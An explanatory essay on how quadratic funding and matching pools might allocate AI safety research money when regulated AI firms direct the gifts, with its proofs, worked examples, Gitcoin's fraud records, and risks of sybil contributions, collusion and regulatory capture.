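# Collusion and capture when regulated AI firms direct matching funds for safety research

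## The arrangement: who pays, who chooses and who is judged

A matching fund adds money from a common pool to projects according to the contributions they attract. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) gives the example of New York City, which at that time matched small gifts to candidates for city office at six to one. When a resident gave a candidate $100, the city added $600, so the resident chose where the city's money went.

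Matching could also fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence. For example, a regulator might oversee five AI companies and have a fixed pool of $10 million for matching gifts in one round. It has lawyers, a few engineers and several hundred research proposals, but no good way of telling which proposals matter. The companies are better able to judge, so the regulator publishes a list of eligible projects and invites them to give to the ones they think important. The companies are then contributors, meaning that their gifts determine how the pool is divided. The regulator might use a fixed ratio, as New York did, or quadratic funding (QF), which sets a project's total at the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions and so favours projects with many backers.

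Some of the proposals on that list, though, would test whether the five companies' own products deceive their users. As contributors, the companies would help decide who examines them and how closely.

### Why firms acting alone pay for too little

Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they paid. Buterin and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, which covers anything for which the cost of serving one more user is far below the average cost of creating it. Much safety research meets both definitions. A team might spend two years developing a method for detecting deceptive model outputs, which a rival company could then copy from the published paper in a week. People who never buy an AI product benefit from the method too. The firm that funds the work therefore pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

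Buterin and colleagues prove that private giving falls short in such cases. Let V(F) be the dollar value that one firm gets from a line of research with total funding F. A firm that considers only its own return gives until the next dollar would bring it just one dollar back, which is where V′(F) = 1. The best funding level for all the beneficiaries is higher, at the point where the next dollar is worth one dollar to them combined. With n identical beneficiaries, private giving stops while the next dollar is still worth n dollars to the group.

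The gap can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that F million dollars of research on detecting deception is worth 2√F million dollars to each of the five firms. The next dollar is worth 1/√F dollars to each firm, so giving stops at $1 million in total, where that value falls to one dollar. The five firms would jointly do best with $25 million, where the next dollar's value to all of them combined, 5/√F, falls to one dollar. If people outside the firms gain as much as all five firms combined, the best total for everyone is $100 million.

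A one-for-one match would raise the total from $1 million to $4 million. A four-to-one match would raise it to $25 million, but the regulator could pick that ratio only if it knew how many firms benefited and by how much. QF is appealing largely because its effective ratio rises with the number of backers, so nobody has to guess it.

This does not apply equally to all safety work. A model that reliably does what customers ask is easier to sell, so firms have their own reasons to pay for some of it, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes heavy investment inside the company. The case for public money is strongest where a firm cannot keep the benefit to itself. This is a problem for letting firms direct the money, because they may well be most enthusiastic about work they would have paid for anyway.

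### Which research is at stake

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and on finding out whether they do. The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI risks, uses a similar definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and adds that systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight.

Safety research in the wider sense also includes security, such as preventing the theft of a model's files, and misuse testing, such as checking whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. Alignment researchers worry about the system itself, whereas in a misuse case the problem is the user, and the model may be doing exactly what that user wants.

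Donors feel differently about results when the research examines their own products. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has reason to be embarrassed by early warning of an epidemic, as it might be by a study that names it and shows that its newest model misleads users.

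Even within alignment research, some projects expose firms to criticism much more than others. In one of the 60 projects announced by the AI Security Institute, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford aim to make the outcome of AI training more predictable by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model as it learns. That work seems unlikely to offend anyone. A firm could therefore support a great deal of alignment research in good faith and still have a blind spot about its own products.

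### What the firms know

Letting firms choose has some advantages. A developer observes its model throughout training, holds the records of how it behaves with customers, and often sees failures before outsiders do. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs access to the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. Firms can also use the results. A safety technique protects people only if developers adopt it, and a company that has put money into a project has some reason to read the findings.

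There is also an economic argument for letting firms direct the funds. Buterin and colleagues designed QF for a sponsor that has money but is "ill-informed about the appropriate goods to create". Such a sponsor could ask the firms for advice, but advice costs nothing to give. A firm that puts $1 million of its own cash behind a project has shown that it wants the work done, and the regulator would learn more from several firms doing so independently than from many consultation responses.

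However, a gift reveals the project's value *to the firm*, while the optimality proof for QF sums over everyone who benefits. If only the five firms contribute, even a QF round that works perfectly leads to $25 million in funding, the amount best for them, rather than the $100 million that would be best for everyone.

The proof by Buterin and colleagues also assumes that extra funding for a good never leaves any participant worse off, though they later discuss letting people pay to reduce funding for things that harm them. The assumption fits this setting badly because a firm whose product fails a test is worse off, at least in the short run. When a firm gives nothing to the testers, the regulator cannot tell whether the firm thinks the test is useless or fears that it will work.

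OpenAI itself writes that in many kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and that independent teams should pursue ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. So the case for letting companies steer research looks good for experiments on frontier models and rather weak for conceptual and theoretical work. A company may know more than anyone about its own failings and still be the least suitable party to choose research into them.

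### Filling the pool and steering it

A firm fills the pool when it contributes money to it, and steers the pool when its gifts influence who receives the pool's money. A firm can do either or both.

The first arrangement is a levy, a compulsory payment set by law or by a regulator. If each of the five companies must pay $2 million and a board with no ties to them picks the projects, the companies provide the money but have no say in how it is spent. A company that dislikes a project cannot withhold its payment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar division for outside safety assessments, with companies paying into a fund that picks the assessors.

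In a voluntary pool, companies provide the money and somebody else chooses which projects to fund. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, works this way. It reached £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The institute drew more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and funded 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed them. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could afford. A donor to such a fund still has one source of leverage because it can decline to give again.

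A matched gift can reverse these roles. If taxpayers supply the whole $10 million and the rule is four to one, a company that gives $500,000 to a project it likes also directs $2 million of public money there, though it put nothing into the pool. Canadian science funding commonly works in a similar way. NSERC, the federal research council for science and engineering, requires university applicants for its Alliance grants to have at least one partner organisation that it can recognise for cost sharing (*Funding opportunities*). The partner may be a company, a public body or a non-profit, and a team cannot apply if no such organisation wants the research.

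A regulator could also combine the levy with the matched gift. The law would require each of the five companies to pay $2 million, and the companies would then decide through much smaller gifts where the $10 million goes. The levy would nominally fund public-interest research, but the industry would choose that research.

Payment in kind also lets donors steer research a little. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are contributing computing and model credits, access to models and technical support to the biosecurity laboratory, rather than cash. Nvidia's pledge of $250 million to British AI safety research the same month was likewise in computing power. A credit that works only on one company's models draws researchers towards those models, whoever sits on the selection board.

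### Four ways the steering can fail

A *sybil contribution* is a gift from one of several identities that a single actor controls. *Collusion* is an agreement among contributors, or between contributors and an outsider, to gain at the expense of other participants. *Shared interest* is a common stake that leads contributors to back the same projects without agreeing to do so. *Capture* occurs when a body meant to serve the public instead serves the firms it funds, oversees or depends on.

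Sybil contributions, collusion, shared interest and capture can all lead to the same allocation of funds. Suppose a project on how politely chatbots refuse requests receives $8 million of the $10 million pool, while a project that tests released models for deception receives almost nothing. One company may have given to the politeness project under its own name and again through nine foundations it controls, which would make the gifts sybil contributions. The five companies may have met and agreed to back that project in order to deprive the other of funds, which would be collusion. It would be shared interest if they never spoke and each gave to the politeness project because it didn't want the deception results publicized. It would be capture if the regulator's staff, who needed the companies' goodwill to keep the fund alive, had quietly ruled tests of released models ineligible, and in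 that case it would hardly matter which companies gave to which project.

A fund that checks identities will detect the nine foundations but nothing else. A ban on agreements won't help where the companies never made one. The theory helps with some of these problems more than others. Buterin and colleagues assume that a fund can verify who its contributors are, which rules out sybil contributions, and they acknowledge that QF may be vulnerable to collusion.

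### How close any existing fund comes

Under the full design, regulated AI firms would direct a pool of funding for AI safety research through matched gifts. This is a proposal, and no fund was running it in early December 2026.

The programme closest in subject is the Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It has no rule under which matching funds follow their gifts, and it has stopped taking applications. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

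Other schemes use the QF formula without having AI firms direct the money. *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, set out a 2024 round in which members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, could each direct $100 to $800. QF would divide a further $100,000 of matching money according to their choices. The projects were mostly community groups and events, and Manifund only suggested a possible later round for technical AI safety. In spring 2026 Giveth, a donation platform, opened a QF round of about $1 million for people who work on the security of the Ethereum blockchain. It gave extra weight to verified security experts, which brings in specialist knowledge without going through the companies.

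Gitcoin, which has distributed more than $60 million through its grants programme and did much to popularise QF, may turn to AI next. In a June 2026 update, Gitcoin (2026) leaned towards applying its tools to the "AI transition", mainly meaning lost jobs, weakened judgment, unreliable information and concentrated power. It asked its community for views but did not open a fund. Its grants programme is closing, and *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026) refers to "the sunset of Gitcoin Grants".

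Governments have not asked the firms for anything of the kind either. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dated commitments that six American companies made that December. Each promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the month, with internal standards and a board review to follow in January. The pledges are voluntary, and none of the dated ones concerns a research fund.

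Evidence about the full design therefore has to come from its parts: matching theory, Gitcoin's record with real contributors, the money AI companies already give to outside researchers, and the experience of other industries that have directed research into their own products.

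## How quadratic funding shares out a pool

When three people each give $1 to a project, quadratic funding sets the project's total at the square of √1 + √1 + √1, which is $9. The donors gave $3, so the fund adds $6. If one person had given the whole $3, the total would be (√3)², or $3, and the fund would add nothing.

If contributor i gives cᵢ, the project receives F = (Σ√cᵢ)². This formula is attractive because it leads self-interested people to fund each project to the level that is best for all of them together, as Buterin and colleagues proved.

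### The proof

Let S be the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so that F = S². Contributor i pays cᵢ and gets a benefit worth Vᵢ(F) dollars from the project, so they choose the cᵢ that maximizes Vᵢ(F) − cᵢ.

1. An extra dollar from contributor i raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ dollars. (This is the derivative of S² with respect to cᵢ, which is 2S × 1/(2√cᵢ).)
2. The contributor stops giving when the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar of benefit. That happens when Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, or equivalently Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S.
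3. Now add this equation up over all contributors. The left side becomes the value of the next dollar to all of them combined. The right side becomes Σ√cᵢ/S, which is S/S, or 1.

Contributors stop giving when another dollar of funding would be worth one dollar to the whole group, which is the condition for the best level of funding.

The quantity S/√cᵢ works like each donor's own matching ratio. A lone donor supplies all of S, so each extra dollar they give adds only one dollar to the project. If a donor supplies a thousandth of S, each extra dollar adds a thousand dollars. The match is largest for people with a small stake in a large project, who have the most reason to let others pay.

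In the earlier example, five AI companies each valued F million dollars of research at 2√F million dollars and, without matching, gave $1 million in total. Under QF, each company gives $1 million and the fund adds $20 million, so the project receives $25 million. Another dollar from any one company would then add five dollars to the project. Those five dollars are worth 20 cents each to that company, or one dollar in total, so it has no reason to give more or less.

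### Which assumptions the proof needs

Step 2 requires each contributor to count only their own benefit. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that QF overspends if even one contributor cares about another's benefit from a project. Each contributor must also decide alone, taking the other gifts as given, so Step 2 does not cover agreements between contributors. Finally, contributors must be verifiably distinct, because one actor posing as twenty would choose all twenty gifts to serve a single interest.

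For quadratic funding to work as intended, contributors must also ignore the cost of the match. That is reasonable if taxpayers or a philanthropist supply the money, and less so if the contributors do. Suppose the regulator charged the five companies equally for the match. Under the formula Buterin and colleagues give for this case, each company would consider its fifth of the bill when deciding how much to give, and the total in the example would fall from $25 million to about $7.7 million. A levy of fixed size avoids the problem because a company's gift doesn't change the amount it pays.

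Step 3 adds up only the contributors' benefits, so people whom the fund's rules exclude drop out of the sum.

The proof also assumes that each additional dollar is worth less than the one before. This may not hold for an experiment that requires $3 million of computing power, because $1 million may produce nothing, and then nobody wants to give unless others do. Buterin and colleagues suggest a window in which people can make and withdraw pledges, so that no donor ends up supporting a project everyone else has abandoned. They also assume that one project's value doesn't depend on another's funding. Two teams building the same deception detector would break that assumption, since funding the first makes the second less useful.

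The proof holds even when wealth is unequal, but it counts benefits in dollars, so a $1 million benefit to one company weighs as much as a $1,000 benefit to each of a thousand people. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has dealt with inequality in some other way.

The original model assumes that contributors know one another's preferences, though its designers say their results do not rely heavily on this. Freitas disagrees in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, citing a 2022 paper co-written with Maldonado. Each person's best gift depends on what everyone else gives, and people who have to guess will usually guess somewhat wrong. Freitas and Maldonado found that QF is then inefficient except in special cases. Letting donors see the running totals and revise their gifts should help, although Freitas says nobody has shown that it restores efficiency. Five companies that follow one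 another's research closely are probably closer to the original assumption than a crowd of strangers would be.

### A pool that is too small

If n people give equal amounts to a project, their gifts add up to n times one gift, but the QF total is n² times one gift, and the fund pays the difference. Ten donors therefore cover a tenth of their project's total, and a thousand donors cover a thousandth. Because the amount the fund owes grows so quickly with the number of donors, no regulator could promise in advance to pay it.

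Buterin and colleagues therefore propose a version in which the fund pays only part of the subsidy. Call the difference between the QF total and the gifts themselves the raw subsidy. The fund pays a fraction α of it, the match weight, and the project receives

F = α(Σ√cᵢ)² + (1 − α)Σcᵢ.

With α = 1 this is full QF, and with α = 0 it is ordinary giving. An extra dollar from contributor i adds α × S/√cᵢ + (1 − α) dollars to the project, so people give less than under full QF. If a project has very many small backers, they stop giving when the next dollar would still be worth about 1/α dollars to the group. At α = 0.1 that is $10, which is far from the ideal of $1 but much better than the $1,000 at which a thousand identical backers would stop without any match. Because 1/α is the same for every such project, Buterin and colleagues argue that the fund divides its limited money about right, even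 though every project is underfunded.

The argument is weaker for projects with few backers. With α = 0.1 again, an extra dollar from one of five equal backers adds $1.40 to their project, so they stop when the next dollar is worth $3.57 to the five of them together. A thousand equal backers stop when it is worth $9.91 to them together. The next dollar would do more good in the project with a thousand backers, but the rule leaves the money in the project with five. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that this version overfunds projects with a few intense supporters relative to others. Five large companies would be supporters of this kind.

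### How Gitcoin runs a round

Gitcoin is a crowdfunding and grants platform that mainly supports open-source software around the Ethereum blockchain. Software foundations, charities and corporations supply its matching money. Miller and colleagues describe a typical round as having a pool of $50,000 to $200,000, a fixed list of projects that its managers have vetted by hand, and a set period in which anyone can donate any amount. When the period ends, the managers work out each project's raw subsidy and scale all the subsidies by the same factor so that they add up to the pool. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) describes a further step, in which the operators check for fake or coordinated donations before payment and may adjust the results. Each project then receives its donations and its share of the pool.

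Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, shows that this scaling is identical to the α version if α is the pool divided by the sum of all the raw subsidies. Pasquini also measured α, the share of the full subsidy that the fund pays. It ended up between about 5% and 8% in the main categories of Gitcoin's seventh round, in September and October 2020. By December the number of contributors had roughly quadrupled and the pools had shrunk, and α was about 2% in two categories and under 1% in the third.

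A larger pool would have helped only briefly. In the seventh round's main categories, the raw subsidies exceeded the pool within four days. New donors increased those pools partway through the round by a quarter, from 120,000 to 150,000 DAI (a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar). The increase barely changed α before new contributions to projects cancelled the effect, and Pasquini found no sign that contributors gave more in response.

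Scarcity also made the division of money less efficient. Pasquini inferred from the pattern of gifts how much the next dollar would be worth to each project's backers. This figure should be the same for every project if the pool is divided efficiently. In a small category where the fund could pay about half the full subsidy, the figures averaged 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In December's most crowded category, they averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 21. The calculation assumes that donors were selfish and well informed, so it is better evidence about the formula than about the actual worth of the projects.

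Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that one project can take, and redistribute any excess to projects below the cap. Gitcoin set the cap at 2.5% in *Grants Round 12*, when it merged three categories into one main round, to stop any single grant from dominating. Giveth ran two rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025, with caps of 5% and 15% (*GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, 2025). Ten projects hit the 5% cap and received $10,000 each, although one had about 600 donors and another had 29. A low cap can therefore erase most of the information that QF is supposed to collect.

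Eligibility rules also strongly affect how much each project receives. Giveth matched only donations of more than $1 from people who had passed an identity check. It also used connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF), a variant that discounts support from within one social group. A software team called Recon complained that it had ranked fifth by money raised and thirteenth by number of donors, but 28th by matching funds. Giveth replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had been eligible, and that four of those came from people who had supported no other project.

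### Two projects and one pool

In the example of the regulator with $10 million, project A would make the training of AI models more predictable, and project B would test the companies' released models for deception. Five firms give $1 million each to A, and 1,000 independent donors give $100 each to B.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Total gifts | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 |
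| QF total | $25 million | $100 million |
| Raw subsidy | $20 million | $99.9 million |
| Share of the pool | 17%, or $1.67 million | 83%, or $8.33 million |
| Gifts plus pool money | $6.67 million | $8.43 million |

The raw subsidies total $119.9 million, so the fund pays about 8% of them. Project B's donors gave a fiftieth as much as the firms but direct five times as much of the pool. Just 448 of them, giving a total of $44,800, would be enough to match the five firms' share of the pool.

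A one-for-one match would do nearly the opposite, giving project A $5 million from the pool and B $100,000, with $4.9 million left over. If the regulator raised the ratio until the pool ran out, A would get 98% of it. A fixed ratio makes giving cheaper by the same amount whether a project has two beneficiaries or two million, and Buterin and colleagues point out that it only rescales the shortfall. In their model, only the person who values the next dollar most has a reason to give under a fixed ratio, so that person has all the influence, whereas under QF every beneficiary has a reason to give something.

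QF favors projects with broad support, but that helps B only if its donors are allowed to contribute. If the regulator decides that individuals know too little about alignment and accepts gifts only from the five firms, B has no contributors, its raw subsidy is zero, and A receives all $10 million. With the same formula, pool and projects, a rule that only individuals may contribute would send all the money to B. The choice of who may contribute therefore determines the outcome before anyone donates, and QF doesn't specify how to make that choice.

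Because the pool is fixed, the projects also compete with each other. Each project's share of the pool is its raw subsidy divided by the sum of all the raw subsidies. If a sixth firm gives $1 million to A, A's raw subsidy rises from $20 million to $30 million. B's donations haven't changed, but its share falls from 83% to 77%, and it loses about $640,000. With an unlimited budget, B would have lost nothing. A company that dislikes a study can therefore reduce its matching funds by donating to a harmless project.

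A step in the proof also fails, because each contributor in the budget-limited model treats α as a fixed number, whereas in practice the managers can calculate it only after the round closes. Freitas observes that the mechanism used in practice is therefore a different one, for which nobody has proved the original efficiency result. One small donor among thousands hardly affects α, but a firm giving $1 million to a two-project round clearly changes it and can take that into account.

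Small changes in how B's supporters organise themselves could matter even more than a new firm. Suppose they can't agree on the best way to test for deception, so they back ten teams with 100 donors each. Each team now has a raw subsidy of $990,000, or $9.9 million for all ten. Project A's share of the pool rises from 17% to 67%, although every donor gives the same amount to the same kind of research as before. Buterin and colleagues see the penalty for splitting as a good thing because it discourages needless fragmentation. But the penalty would disadvantage a young research field in which scattered groups try different methods, particularly if the firms had already settled on one project.

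A cap could also help the firms. With a limit of 60% per project, B would get $6 million and the $2.3 million excess would go to A. Gitcoin's caps protect small projects from popular ones, but a cap treats a project with a few rich supporters the same as one with little support.

Two changes to the payment rules would alter the firms' position further. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) studies a version in which projects receive only pool money and the fund keeps the gifts, possibly for a later round. In the example, the firms would then pay $5 million to send $1.67 million to A, a poor bargain unless they care a lot about B's share. The second change would allow negative gifts, which subtract their square root from a project's sum instead of adding it. If each firm spent another $1 million against B, B's QF total would drop from $100 million to $25 million,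 the same as A's. Buterin and colleagues suggest negative gifts might help police fraud, but warn of the danger of letting people defund what they dislike. In a fund for research into the contributors' own products, that danger seems reason enough not to allow them.

### Matching without a pool

All of these versions need a sponsor. When the contributors are the most powerful parties involved, there may be nobody above them to supply the pool. Another variant of QF tries to do without a sponsor by using a contract under which each party pays more as the others pay more. Its proposed uses include AI companies sharing the extra cost of making their systems safe, for instance by funding safety research or building a dataset that all of them need.

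Each party first sets a limit on what it could ever owe. The contract keeps track of h, the sum of the square roots of everyone's payments, and charges each party

payment = limit × (2/π) × arctan(h × speed),

where the speed determines how fast the payment climbs towards the limit. Since the payments depend on h and h depends on the payments, a computer begins with a guess, calculates the payments, recalculates h, and repeats this until the numbers settle.

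Suppose five companies each set a limit of $2 million and the contract uses a speed of 0.2, counting money in millions. Each company pays $1 million. If a sixth joins on the same terms, each payment rises to about $1.16 million and the total rises from $5 million to almost $7 million. The sixth company adds nearly $2 million to the total by paying $1.16 million, so joining is worthwhile even for a company that would not have given that much on its own.

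The design still has some problems. Every company would prefer the slowest possible speed for itself, so the contract has to set the speed. If companies that join later get slower speeds, every company has a reason to wait. Fake identities are also a problem, as in ordinary quadratic funding. But the contract removes one worry about AI companies directing a matching fund, because there is no public money for them to steer. The companies would still choose the research, and people outside them would have no part in that choice.

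### Whether QF suits philanthropy

Freitas concludes that QF will generally be a poor choice for philanthropists. Donation-matching campaigns usually aim to bring in more money, but QF brings in little extra when the pool has to cover nearly the whole cost of popular projects. It is also hard to use well. If 1,000 people give $1 each, their project gets $1 million, and if one of them gives $2 instead, the total rises by more than $800. Few donors would work that out, and the proof depends on them doing so. QF suits a foundation seeking expert advice even less, in Freitas's view, because the experts are neither selfish nor spending their own money. There is also no good reason to give a project that five experts like 25 times as much as a project that one expert likes. Freitas would let the experts vote instead.

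Several of these objections are weaker for AI companies. The regulator already has its pool and mainly wants to know how to spend it. The companies would be spending their own money, largely for their own benefit, and they have staff who can do the arithmetic. Freitas, replying to a reader, expects large companies to come closer than individuals to the behaviour the theory describes.

The objection to the 25-fold increase is harder to dismiss. In the proof, the large match makes up for each beneficiary holding back in the hope that others will pay. A company that gives for publicity, or to a project it would have funded anyway, has not held back, so the match pays far too much.

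One reader suggested giving experts a sum that they could either keep or spend on projects, so that they would be choosing with their own money. Another reader gave a better reply, that QF should be compared with no coordination rather than with a perfect outcome. Freitas broadly agreed. In the five-company example, a fund that paid half of the full subsidy would spend $6 million and draw $3 million from the companies, for a total of $9 million. The ideal is $25 million, but the companies would give only $1 million on their own, and nothing if the fund made a plain grant of $6 million.

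A two-for-one match would produce the same $9 million, though. With a single project and identical backers, QF has no advantage over a well-chosen fixed ratio. It has an advantage when some projects have many more beneficiaries than others and the sponsor doesn't know which.

Experience so far is mixed. Manifold, a prediction-market company, used QF for its first round of charitable giving in 2022 and then dropped it. One of its team wrote under Freitas's post that QF had neither encouraged people to donate more nor divided the money particularly well. Gitcoin used QF as one of six methods in its October 2025 programme, where about 1,300 donors gave $36,657 and so steered $300,000 of matching money. Reviews of that programme found QF "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of software infrastructure, and in one of the two QF rounds the money clustered around analytics and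 other easily visible tools. The donors were mostly giving small sums to software they had heard of, so these results are weak evidence of how five companies with research departments would choose. They do suggest that opening the fund to the public, which rescues project B in the example, would work less well for research the public has never heard of.

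## One contributor posing as many

Quadratic funding gives a project more money when it has more backers, so donors have a reason to invent some. Suppose one donor gives c dollars to a project that nobody else supports. If the donor gives under one name, the total is (√c)², or c, and the fund adds nothing. If the donor secretly divides the gift equally among k identities, each gives c/k, the square roots add up to √(kc), and the total is kc, which is k times as much. A gift of $1,000 split among 20 names therefore produces a total of $20,000.

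A fixed matching ratio rewards a contributor for posing as many only if the fund limits the match for each donor. New York City's six-to-one match covered only the first $175 from each donor, according to Buterin and colleagues. Somebody giving $1,750 would have attracted $1,050 from the city under one name and $10,500 by splitting the gift evenly among ten names.

The weakness is hard to design away. A fund that can't check identities can't tell a thousand people giving $100 each from one person giving $100,000 under a thousand names, so it has to pay the same in both cases. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about measures of inequality. If a measure stays the same however people split their wealth among false names, it can depend only on the total wealth, which makes it useless for measuring inequality. By the same logic,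 a matching rule that ignores splitting can depend only on the total given, so it can't reward broad support.

### When a second identity pays

Buterin and colleagues describe a fraud against a fund with a match weight α of 0.1, so it pays a tenth of the full subsidy. One person gives $x through each of 20 identities to a cause that is really their own bank account. The person pays $20x, and by the paper's calculation the account receives 0.1 × (20√x)², or $40x. They put the minimum size for a profitable fraud at 1/α identities, which is ten here.

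This threshold is too high because it is based only on the matched part of the payment. Under the paper's own budget-limited formula, the project also receives a fraction 1 − α of the gifts themselves. That adds $18x, for a total of $58x. In general, k identities pay kx and get back αk²x + (1 − α)kx. The profit is αk(k − 1)x, which is positive whenever k is at least two. At α = 0.1, two identities giving $100 each get back $220. The 1/α threshold would be right for a fund that kept the gifts and paid out only α times the quadratic total.

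A low match weight discourages petty fraud. The profit on each dollar given through k identities is α(k − 1), so at an α of 2%, the level Gitcoin's rounds sometimes reached in 2020, two identities earn a 2% profit and it takes 51 to double the money. But an AI company that wants to steer research doesn't need its money back, so the low profit doesn't matter to it. If it was going to give $1 million to a project anyway, its only extra cost is setting up the identities.

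In the two-project example, project A, with five firms giving $1 million each, gets about 17% of the $10 million pool, and project B, with 1,000 small donors, gets the rest. Now suppose each firm routes its $1 million through 20 entities it controls, at $50,000 each. A's quadratic total rises from $25 million to $500 million, its raw subsidy to $495 million, and its share of the pool to about 83%. Contributions to both projects are unchanged, but B's matching money falls from $8.3 million to $1.7 million.

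The firms wouldn't need that many entities, since five each would give A 55% of the pool. They wouldn't all have to cheat, either. If one firm used 20 entities while the other four gave honestly, A's share would rise to 40%. That firm would redirect $2.3 million with 19 extra names, or about $123,000 per extra name. B's donors could undo most of the damage by also splitting their gifts 20 ways, but that would require a thousand people to commit the same fraud.

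### Why fees are not enough

A fund may not be able to rely on the cost of creating identities to limit their number. Some evidence comes from crypto organisations that make decisions by votes among holders of a digital token. Under quadratic voting, each wallet gets votes equal to the square root of its tokens, which is meant to reduce the influence of large holders. But anyone can open more wallets for a small fee.

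Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that charging a fee for each extra wallet can't restore the intended effect. If the fee is *c* tokens, their formula implies that an attacker does best by putting *c* tokens in each wallet, so half the budget goes on fees. A budget of *a* tokens then buys *a*/(2√*c*) votes. Doubling the budget doubles the votes, just as it would with one vote per token. Higher fees make each vote more expensive, but the number of votes still grows in proportion to the budget.

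They then replayed the ten most recent completed votes, as of April 2026, in each of five organisations: ENS, Compound, Uniswap, Arbitrum and ZKsync. For each vote they calculated what an attacker would have to spend to match the combined voting power of everyone who voted. At Uniswap this averaged $302.6 million with one vote per token, but $74,900 under quadratic voting with split wallets, about 4,000 times less. ZKsync had the smallest reduction, from $40.7 million to $34,700, a factor of 1,172. Without splitting, the same $74,900 would have bought only 1/259 of the votes needed at Uniswap. The replay assumes that other holders don't react, although a visible attack might bring out more voters.

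These factors for voting power don't apply to a matching fund. A voter still has the tokens after the vote and can sell them, whereas a donor has spent the gift unless the project secretly returns it. An attacker who narrowly wins a vote gets the whole decision, while a project that only equals all its rivals combined gets half the pool. A matching fund can also examine the gifts before it pays anyone.

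Matching is more exposed in one respect, though. Quadratic funding squares the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so the attacker's total is a²/(4c), and doubling the budget quadruples it. If a firm has $1 million to spend and a new company costs $1,000 to set up, it could create 500 companies that each give $1,000 to project A, for a quadratic total of $250 million. Even with no other backer, project A would get 71% of the pool against B's 1,000 real donors. A regulator would presumably notice 500 unfamiliar companies, but the protection would then come from checking who the contributors are.

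### What Gitcoin found

Gitcoin had to learn to make such checks while its rounds were running. The *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* describes a combination of human reviewers, fixed rules and a machine-learning model built by the engineering firm BlockScience. If a reviewer had looked at an account and was confident that it was fake, that judgment was final. If nobody had looked, a rule decided where one applied, and the model scored the rest. In the twelfth round, people reviewed 17% of accounts, rules covered 10% and the model handled 73% (Bernardineli, 2021, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*). Summaries by bsci-gitcoin, BlockScience's team for this work, list shared internet addresses and the creation dates of GitHub accounts as the most useful clues in the eleventh round.

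Gitcoin didn't always penalize flagged accounts. In the ninth round the system flagged more accounts than reviewers could check, so Gitcoin decided to absorb the loss and pay every project at least what it was expecting. After the eleventh round, the stewards who approve Gitcoin's payments voted to stop matching gifts from flagged accounts.

The shares of donated dollars in the table below come from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*. The estimates of how many donors were fake come from human-reviewed samples, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

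| Round | Accounts flagged | Share of donors flagged | Estimated share of fake donors | Flagged accounts' share of donated dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, September 2021 | 853 | 5% | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | not given |
| 12th, December 2021 | 8,100 | 28% | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 22% |
| 13th, March 2022 | 2,071 | 12% | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 5% |
| 14th, June 2022 | 16,073 | 36% | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 19% |
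| 15th, September 2022 | 9,176 | 23% | not given | 17% |

The dollar figures are rough. For the fourteenth round, the later report puts the flagged accounts' gifts at $337,143, while Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives $879,000 and calls it a "fraud tax". Both figures are for money the flagged accounts gave, not matching money they diverted.

In the earlier rounds, Gitcoin used "fraud tax" to mean how much the division of the pool would change if the suspected accounts lost their match, which is closer to the real harm. For the tenth round, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10* (Bernardineli, 2021) put this tax at $14,395, or 2.05% of a $700,000 pool, although the flagged accounts made up 9% of donors. For the eleventh, Gitcoin (2022) reported $5,787, or 0.61% of the pool.

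Large numbers of fake donors don't necessarily divert much money. Many of those flagged in 2022 were "airdrop farmers", who give small sums in the hope that projects will later give valuable tokens to their supporters. If they spread their gifts across hundreds of projects, they change the division of the pool much less than if they all backed one.

In its fifteenth round, Gitcoin uncovered a targeted attack by a ring of 33 projects that stood to collect about $250,000 in matching money. Buterin and colleagues point out that, under the plain formula, a group gains nothing by splitting its project into several with the same donors. But Gitcoin capped the match for each project, so a group could get past the cap by adding fake projects. After Gitcoin discounted the flagged accounts, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000 each.

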